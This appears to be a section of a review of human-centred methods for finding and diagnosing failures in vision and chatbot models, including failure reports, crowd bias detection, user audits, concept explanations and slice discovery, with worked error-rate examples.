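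### Failure conditions hidden by the average

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) later used the same data in *Towards Accountable AI* to find out when the captions fail. Their method, Pandora, groups photographs by the objects in them and trains a decision tree for each group to predict whether workers will find a caption satisfactory. Each branch of a tree is a readable condition, such as "the detector reported a kite". Some features come from workers, who say what the photograph really shows and how good each component's output is. Others, such as the detected words and their confidence scores, come from the system.

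Workers were satisfied with 57.8% of the captions overall, but satisfaction varied widely between groups of photographs. They were satisfied with every caption in a group of vegetable photographs, 80% in a baseball group, 59% in a kitchen group and 46% in a group showing men with phones, ties and hats.

When the researchers grouped photographs by the detector's words instead of the workers', satisfaction in the baseball group fell to 63%. The system therefore did well on real baseball photographs, but the detector also reported baseball where there was none. It reported a cat in 20% of all photographs, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of its cat reports were false.

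The trees gave narrower conditions. Among photographs that the detector associated with baseball, the caption was usually wrong if the detector had also reported a kite. Captions for kitchen photographs often failed when someone was standing. The researchers looked at these photographs and found that "standing" was too general, and that people preferred captions with verbs such as "cook" or "prepare". The conditions show where failures are concentrated but not why they happen, so a developer who read only this branch might have tried to improve the detection of standing people.

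With the workers' descriptions of the contents as features, the trees for separate groups correctly classified 76% of captions. A single tree for all photographs correctly classified 60%, hardly better than the 57.8% from always guessing "satisfactory". Some of the separate trees added little. The tree for trains was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing "satisfactory", while the tree for tennis was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 65.6%. The 30 groups averaged about 33 photographs each, so some branches probably depend on only a few photographs.

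Trees that used the system's own signals were at least as accurate, at about 79%. Once workers have rated enough captions, a system like this could flag its own likely failures without further human help. But only the workers' descriptions could reveal that most of the cats reported in the captions weren't in the images.

### Failure reports and the hypotheses they suggest

Nushi and colleagues decided in advance which components workers should examine. Cabrera and colleagues instead collected failure reports, in which people describe in their own words how or why a model failed. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw three inputs on which a model had failed and wrote a sentence about each, earning $1 in total.

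The researchers did this for two systems. The first detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces and was over 99% accurate. Its errors are obvious, so workers wrote 163 reports on what they thought had caused them. The second writes captions for pictures of animals, and workers wrote 55 reports describing what was wrong with the captions. Workers often mentioned frisbees, because the model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee whether or not there was one.

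Cabrera and colleagues intend the method for users of working systems, but the workers in this study didn't have to discover any errors. The study shows that people can describe failures when they see them, but it doesn't show how many they would notice by themselves.

A program called Deblinder then extracts key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map, with similar phrases such as "hat" and "helmet" close together and common phrases in larger type. A developer can collect reports that seem to describe the same problem, then check whether the model has that problem by running it on new pictures that fit the description. The developer can also edit a picture, for example by darkening clear frames, and see whether the prediction changes.

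Ten people with at least three years of machine-learning experience tried Deblinder on the eyeglasses reports, in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two were software developers. After merging similar ideas, the researchers counted eight hypotheses:

| Suspected cause of failure | Participants who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
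| Covered eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Oddly positioned glasses | 1 |

Cabrera and colleagues write that all ten participants found consistent failures with supporting evidence. They don't report how many of the eight hypotheses were confirmed by testing, or the model's error rate for any of them. Agreement between participants can't replace these figures, because everyone read the same 163 reports. If many workers blamed the rims, many participants would too, whether or not the workers were right.

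Like Scalpel-HS's descriptions, failure reports cover only errors, so a suspected cause may be just as common among correct predictions. Suppose 10,000 people with glasses use the system, 2,000 of them have clear frames, and the model misses 1% of glasses of every kind. There will be 100 errors, 20 of them on people with clear frames. If those 20 people all blame their frames, the developer will see a convincing pattern, although clear frames make no difference. Cabrera and colleagues add that the real cause may be something else the pictures share, such as clear frames worn low on the nose.

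They tested whether acting on the most common hypotheses could improve the model. They retrained it with 673 extra pictures of clear glasses or covered faces, and compared this with adding 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses. The first group gave better results for almost every size of training set, although its advantage shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the original data had too few pictures of at least one of the two kinds. They did not test the two kinds separately, or test other hypotheses such as shadows or eyebrows.

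### Asking a crowd whether a dataset is skewed

Most participants in the Deblinder study blamed the data for the systematic failures they had seen in their own work. One had built a hand tracker that tended to fail at the edge of the screen, and traced the problem to training pictures with the hands mostly in the middle. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Detection of Sampling Biases in Image Datasets*, wanted to find such skews before anyone trains a model. They divided the work into three steps:

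1. Workers look at a random sample of images and write a question and answer about something the images have in common, such as "Which way are the airplanes facing?" and "Right".
2. Other samples go to workers along with the merged questions. A worker answers a question only if at least half the images in the sample share the same answer.
3. Workers read a statement based on the answers, such as "Airplanes face right", and judge whether it is true of the real world or only of the dataset.

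Hu and colleagues report that the method worked both on datasets with planted biases and on widely used real datasets. Kalananthan, Kichutkin and colleagues later built a public website for it (*MindSet*, 2024). Their demonstration used invented answers, so it adds no evidence about how well crowds do.

The second step needs many workers per question. If a sample contains 15 airplanes and each faces left or right, one direction will always have a majority. In a perfectly balanced dataset, about half the workers would answer "right" and half "left". If 80% of the airplanes face right, over 99% of workers would see a majority facing right. A skew therefore shows up as agreement between workers. MindSet keeps only the answer closest in meaning to the average of all answers to a question, so it could pass "right" on to the third step even when the workers were evenly split.

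In the third step, workers compare the dataset with their own idea of the world, which depends on where they live. The pedestrians in Balayn and colleagues' images were photographed in Hong Kong and mostly had dark hair, which a worker in Hong Kong might consider normal but one in Stockholm might consider a skew. Kalananthan and colleagues warn that a narrow group of participants would give a one-sided view of a dataset, and that paying people per question could produce many unsuitable questions.

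A skew in the data does not always cause a model to fail. Developers often flip training images from left to right at random, so the model sees about as many airplanes facing left as right. A model may also learn to recognise airplanes by their wings and tail, which look much the same in both directions. To find out whether the skew causes errors, a developer has to compare the model's accuracy on airplanes facing each way. If the dataset has almost no airplanes facing left, the test images must come from another source, because a test set with the same skew would hide any problem.

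A model can also fail when its dataset matches the world. The crowd would not call "Most kitchens have an oven" a bias, because it is true, but a model trained on typical kitchens might fail on one without an oven. The third step is best at finding where the data misrepresent the world, but rare cases may need attention even if the data represent them in the right proportion.

A possible skew is easier to measure once someone has named it. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) uses crowd workers to check whether a dataset covers each group within a known attribute, such as gender. But someone must choose the attribute first, and few people would think to check the direction of airplanes.

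### Audits by people who use the system

Users of an image generator may know more than its developers about how pictures misrepresent a place, a job or a disability. In a user-led audit, people draw on their own experience to test a system for harmful or biased behaviour. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent study because it follows the findings from the users to people who develop such systems.

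Before building their tool, Deng and colleagues watched 11 people test Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written prompts. One started with "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in how the program pairs people with objects, and tried the same prompt with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. Several found problems more easily in pictures of places they had lived in or activities they knew, but all except one had to be told to use their own experience. Without that instruction, even a diverse group would therefore have left much of its knowledge unused.

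WeAudit shows users the images for two prompts side by side, along with other people's findings. Users write structured reports that others can discuss and check. In the main study, 45 users audited Stable Diffusion over three weeks. They reported biases and harms in its images that developers might otherwise have overlooked.

Ten people who work on generative AI in industry then reviewed WeAudit and the reports. They found the reports useful enough to act on and could imagine using the tool in their own work. However, these were opinions about a research tool, and interviews can't show that a report leads to a better product.

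Auditors now also use language models. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 auditors tested shopping chatbots with and without AI assistance. The assistants suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

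However, the auditors often accepted the flags and drafts with few changes. If a person approves a draft without changing it, the report may contain little of their own experience, which was the reason for asking users. The suggestions also influenced what auditors tried next, so a group using the same assistant could all miss the problems it misses.

### What the number of reports measures

People can report only what they recognise as wrong. This is a serious limit for the captioning system, because its intended users can't see the photographs and have no easy way to tell when a caption mentions a nonexistent blender. Nushi and colleagues could measure such errors because their workers saw the photographs.

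Most failures in chatbot conversations seem to pass without comment. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection. In 79% of the failures they identified, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Users who object in the chat may still never send the developer a report, so the remaining 21% is not a reporting rate.

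Potts and Sudhof also replaced the original replies, which date from about 2024, with replies from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of the remaining ones were still invisible. This second result is less direct, because the original users never saw the new replies.

The number of reports about a failure depends on four things:

reports ≈ uses × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

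Differences in the last two can easily reverse the order of two problems. In this invented example, a chatbot has one obvious failure and one subtle one:

| | Obvious failure | Subtle failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 uses | 200 | 5,000 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 2% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 20% |
| Reports | 90 | 20 |

The subtle failure is 25 times as common but produces fewer than a quarter as many reports, so a developer who began with the most-reported failure would start with the wrong one.

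Even if everyone reported every failure, raw report counts would give more weight to failures that affect large groups of users. Suppose a system fails 30% of the time for a group that accounts for 1% of uses, and 1% of the time for everyone else. In 100,000 uses, the small group would send 300 reports and the others 990. To see that the system fails far more often for the small group, the developer must divide each group's reports by its number of uses.

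The number of reports is also a poor measure of severity. Park and colleagues mention books on mushroom foraging, suspected of being AI-generated, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste. Experts consider this advice life-threatening, but a beginner who buys such a book sees no reason to complain about it, though they might well report a misspelt title.

A single report can still be very valuable, since it may describe a problem that nobody on the development team would have thought of. The developer then has to measure how common the problem is in ordinary use, including cases where nobody complained, just as with errors found by people paid to look for them.

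The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the auditors had covered, in addition to seeing a summary of failures. An absence of reports about refunds, for instance, means little if nobody asked the chatbot about refunds. The practitioners also wanted to be able to repeat successful attacks to check whether a fix had worked.

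## Whether named concepts and failure patterns help the people who use them

A developer given a list of concepts or a suspected failure pattern still has to interpret it. Researchers test whether people can do this by asking them to predict a model's output, decide whether the model is fit to use, or say where it fails.

### Guessing what the model will predict

Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021), in *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, built a procedure for collecting concepts for a dataset from a crowd. They focused on how finely the concepts divide the data and which other examples people see alongside them. They then ran crowdsourced experiments to test how concept-based explanations affected people's ability to estimate a classifier's predictions. A balance between coarse and fine concepts helped people most with this task.

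This is plausible because "vehicle body" is too coarse to separate ambulances from vans, and "hinge of the left rear door" is so fine that people may not find it in the photograph. Long lists of concepts also take effort to use. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants guess a model's prediction for ten images by recognising concepts and applying an explanation to them. The explanations use 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or show ten example images instead. The 2023 version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, shows a "bedroom" prediction explained by 37 concepts, some of them harder for a model to learn than "bedroom" itself, and warns that such explanations can overwhelm people.

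The concept explanations in these tests are weighted sums. A very short one might be:

score for "bedroom" = −2 + 3 × bed + 1.5 × lamp − 2.5 × sink

Each concept counts as 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 if it isn't, and the model predicts "bedroom" if the score is positive. A room with a bed and a lamp scores 2.5, and a room with a lamp and a sink scores −3. Anyone who can spot the three objects can work out the prediction.

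But the weights come from a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concepts, so they reflect association and not necessarily cause. Suppose that a network uses only beds to recognise bedrooms. In 1,000 photographs, 300 show a bed, 285 of those also show a pillow, and 10 others show a pillow without a bed. Someone who believes that the network looks for pillows will wrongly predict its output for only 25 photographs, the 15 with a bed but no pillow and the 10 with a pillow but no bed. This person would do very well on a prediction test, but would wrongly expect covering the pillow to change the output. A developer who wants to repair the network needs to know that it relies on the bed.

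Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) address this in *CHIME* by estimating how concepts influence one another and then calculating each concept's effect on the model's output. They found evidence on two image models that their explanations reflected the concepts that caused the predictions. Beds and pillows would probably still be hard to separate, like a cardinal's crest and red plumage.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT, their automatic concept extractor, on a benchmark of how useful explanations are to people. They found a significant improvement in two of the benchmark's three scenarios, but not in the third.

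People may also fail to notice that a concept is wrong. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants wrote labels for concepts that were precise, too general, wrong about an action, wrong about a relation, or irrelevant. Of the labels, 77% mentioned a relation, such as a relation to the tracks, 39% mentioned an action, and 9% mentioned a surface feature. Labels for concepts that were too general contained about as much information as labels for concepts that misrepresented the scene. These figures measure what kinds of information the labels contained, not whether it was correct, but they suggest that a developer couldn't identify misleading concepts by looking for vague labels.

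### Flaws that nobody suspects

A prediction test assumes that the user is looking at the right images. Adebayo and colleagues consider an engineer who has to check a network that grades knee X-rays but doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag. A saliency map can highlight the tag only if the engineer looks at an X-ray that has one. If 2% of X-rays have a tag and the engineer looks at 20 at random, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 has one. TCAV would help only if someone proposed "hospital tag" as a concept, and ACE's segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the researchers tried.

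To find out what people do in this situation, they asked 200 participants to assess networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the networks relied on a planted signal and some did not. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

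| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warned | Flawed network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the flawed network, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective in practice against a signal the user doesn't suspect.

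The explanations were still of some use. Among people who weren't warned, the flawed network's median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any kind of explanation. For SmoothGrad and TCAV, this was also one point below the sound network. The influential training images lowered both networks' ratings equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart. With TCAV, the warning also lowered both medians by one point, which left the gap unchanged but moved the flawed network from doubtful to rejected. An auditor who becomes more suspicious of every network will also reject good ones. However, smaller differences may not show up in medians on a five-point scale.

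There is also some dispute about whether explanations lack the information or people just can't see it. On images without the tag, SmoothGrad maps from flawed and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.33 to 0.41, which is weak or barely above weak by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb. The planted tag had therefore changed the maps even for images that didn't contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on this problem and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown signals. An engineer with only one network would still struggle to use such differences without a sound version for comparison.

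These results limit what planted-bias experiments can establish. The chance of finding a flaw is roughly

P(found) = P(someone suspects it) × P(the explanation confirms it, once suspected)

If an explanation confirms 90% of suspected flaws but people suspect only 10% of flaws, they will find 9%. SECA's annotators knew which biases to expect, so that experiment mostly measured how often explanations confirm a suspected flaw. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes earlier user studies with similar designs. In one, people see the explanations of a model with a known bug and say whether they would trust it. In another, they choose between two models, one of which has a bug. Such tests use bugs that their designers could think of, and people who are made to choose between two models also learn that there may be something to find. A stricter test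 would give people a single network without mentioning flaws, and would include enough sound networks to count false alarms.

The choice of cases can make a model look better than it is, even if every explanation is accurate. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) studied systems that choose which cases to show a person. These are usually the cases on which the model is least certain, so the person rarely sees its confident errors. They call this distortion narrative bias and define it as the average error on the cases shown minus the model's true error. If the model is wrong on 5% of the cases shown and 20% of all cases, the bias is −15 percentage points, and the person will overestimate the model's accuracy.

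### From a group of errors to a hypothesis

Slice discovery starts from the model's errors. An algorithm searches a set of labelled images for groups of similar images on which a trained model often fails, so nobody has to suspect a particular failure beforehand. A person then looks at each group, called a slice, and describes it, for example as "stop signs in snow".

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. They used two algorithms:

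- Domino represents each image by the numbers that CLIP, a network trained on images and text, assigns to it. It groups images by these numbers together with the true labels and the model's predictions, then returns the groups with the largest gap between labels and predictions.
- PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own internal activations and its confidence. It ranks groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group with 50 errors in 100 images (0.5 × 50 = 25) comes before one with 15 errors in 20 (0.75 × 15 = 11.25).

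The model was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs from MS COCO. The researchers planted no flaws. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and took four slices per object from each algorithm. As a baseline, they made 20 more groups by picking missed objects at random.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing how the researchers had formed them, and three participants saw each group. For every group, a participant looked at 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described where the model seemed to do badly, and ticked the images that fitted the description.

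Johnson and colleagues then searched for images that matched each of the 180 descriptions and checked the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 descriptions. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical images of the same object.

| What participants saw | Correct descriptions | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
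|---|---|---|
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

For correctness, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's and matched the descriptions equally well, but about half of the descriptions were wrong.

Earlier evaluations had often judged an algorithm by whether people could see what the images in a slice had in common. In this study, the number of images that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms are partly responsible because they search for groups with many errors. An algorithm may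 therefore pick the images of giraffes with zebras on which the model does worst, although the model does well on most such images.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms (they agreed that one showed broccoli on pizza, for example), and all three differed for 30%. A team could treat three different descriptions as hypotheses to test, but a developer who asks one person will get only one of them.

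The percentages of correct descriptions depend on how the researchers measured the gap. Their search tended to return clear, typical pictures, so they compared each group with the 100 images most similar to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". The model detected 88% of the broccoli in those images but 58% in the whole test set. A group on which it detected 60% would therefore count as a failure, although that is slightly above its rate for all broccoli. When the researchers compared each group with the whole class instead, fewer descriptions counted as correct, but Domino still had the highest percentage.

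The matching images also came from the same test set the algorithms had searched. Suppose a description matches 40 images, including 13 from the slice, and the model fails on all 13. If it detects 88% of the objects in the other 27, its accuracy on the 40 is 59%. The description would then pass with a gap of 29 points, even though the other 27 images show no sign of a problem. Some descriptions may pass for this reason unless the slice's own images are excluded. The search for matches used CLIP, as Domino does, which could have favoured Domino's slices. The study is good evidence that convincing descriptions are often wrong, but its estimate of how often is less reliable.

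### Checking a pattern against correct predictions

Suppose the developer of the ambulance classifier looks at ten ambulances that it labelled as vans, and eight of the photographs were taken at night. Darkness seems to be the cause. To check, the developer collects 1,000 new photographs of ambulances without looking at the predictions first, and counts the correct predictions as well as the errors. Here are two possible results:

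| | Night photographs | Errors at night | Day photographs | Errors by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness makes no difference | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Darkness matters | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 10 (1.25%) |

In both cases, 80% of the errors are on night photographs, so ten errors picked at random would look much the same. In the first case, the pattern disappears when the developer counts the night photographs that the classifier got right. Slice discovery can make the problem worse, because it is designed to group errors that look alike.

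The check needs enough photographs. If the true error rate at night is 20%, a developer who checks 15 new night photographs has about a one in six chance of seeing at most one error, and may wrongly drop the hypothesis. With 40 photographs, the chance of seeing at most two errors is under 1%. If the developer tests twenty hypotheses on small samples, one or two may pass by luck, so it is worth using other photographs to retest the ones that pass.

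The way the developer searches for new cases also affects how accurate the model appears. Johnson and colleagues tried two search methods on five descriptions, such as "a photo of an airplane with people". Even among the images that matched the descriptions, the model's average accuracy was 47% with one method and 30% with the other. For example, a search for "ambulance at night" might return mostly well-lit ambulances outside hospitals and miss the dark roads where the classifier fails.

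Some of Johnson and colleagues' participants wanted to do this kind of checking themselves. Several asked to see more than the 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others to check how good a description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that look for counter-evidence, such as night photographs that the classifier labels correctly. This is sensible because many existing tools retrieve the cases most similar to those that prompted the hypothesis.

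### How developers use explanations and machine-written descriptions

Developers work with more than a single explanation. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, point out that little is known about which kind of explanation helps with which step of finding bugs, although researchers often present explanations as obvious tools for the job. They used a formative study and repeated co-creation to investigate how practitioners could interact with explanations. In the ambulance example, the developer might want saliency maps to suggest that darkness matters, then a search tool and a table of error rates to test that idea. A study that scores one explanation on one task can miss how developers combine these tools.

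*Faulty or Ready?* (2023), their later study of how practitioners handle failures before deployment, recommends a library of best practices, specialised training, and interfaces that use the material practitioners produce while handling failures. So better explanations alone would probably not be enough.

Software can now suggest the hypotheses as well. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) asks a language model which attributes might cause trouble, such as an unusual background for a cow. It then uses CLIP as a stand-in for the tested model, so it can try written descriptions instead of photographs. Developers can therefore look for failures without collecting labelled images, even in situations their existing images don't show. But CLIP may fail where the tested model succeeds, or the reverse, so developers still need photographs to confirm a suspected failure.

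*HiBug2* (2025) finds error slices automatically and describes them by their attributes. Four machine-learning and computer-vision practitioners used it and its predecessor, HiBug, to look for slices in a model that classifies species of bear. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence of its slices, the range of attributes it covered, the insight it gave and the overall experience. If they had been choosing at random, all four would have picked it on a given criterion one time in 16, so this isn't strong evidence even of a general preference. Preference is also a different question from the one Johnson and colleagues asked, because people can prefer the more coherent slices and still draw wrong conclusions from them.

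Johnson and colleagues had people describe the slices partly because work from 2022 had reported that model-written descriptions were often nonsensical. That reason is much weaker now that models describe photographs well. A model could also sort thousands of new photographs by whether they match a description, and people could then verify a random sample of the matches. Checking descriptions on fresh data would then take far less work than it did in 2023. Researchers still need to test whether people would reject a fluent but false description, since Park and colleagues' auditors often accepted AI-written drafts with few changes.

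### Whether repairs reduce errors on new data

A correct description is useful if it leads to a better model. Cabrera and colleagues came closest to testing this with descriptions written by people. They retrained their eyeglasses detector on pictures chosen to fit the two most common hypotheses about its failures, and the detector improved. This shows that a repair based on failure reports can work, although one of the hypotheses may have contributed nothing.

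Popordanoska and colleagues tested a system for repairing models. It summarises a model as a short list of rules, such as one that predicts death for hepatitis patients aged 39 to 48 with a high level of a certain enzyme. A doctor who knows the rule is wrong can supply a counterexample for the model to train on. In the tests, a program took the doctor's place, and the repaired models did at least as well on held-out data as models trained with the usual ways of choosing examples. A real doctor might misread a rule or fail to think of a counterexample. The researchers acknowledge that reading a summary of the whole model takes more effort than reading an explanation of one case.

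A repair can also do harm elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on a false hypothesis wastes effort and may make the model worse on other groups. Even a true one can have this effect. Suppose that 5% of ambulance photographs are taken in the rain, and that retraining on rainy photographs cuts the error rate on them from 40% to 20% but raises it on all others from 5% to 6%:

before: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%

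after: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.7%

The repair halved the errors in the rain and left the total almost unchanged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an ambulance in the rain than on a dry day. The repair would look like a great success to a developer who tested only rainy photographs and like no improvement to one who looked only at the total.

A better experiment would retrain the same model several times, each time adding the same number of images but choosing them differently: to fit confirmed hypotheses, to fit refuted ones, or at random. The researchers would then measure each version's errors on new images, both inside and outside the groups people had described. If the images for refuted hypotheses helped just as much, the improvement would come from more varied data and not from knowing where the model fails.
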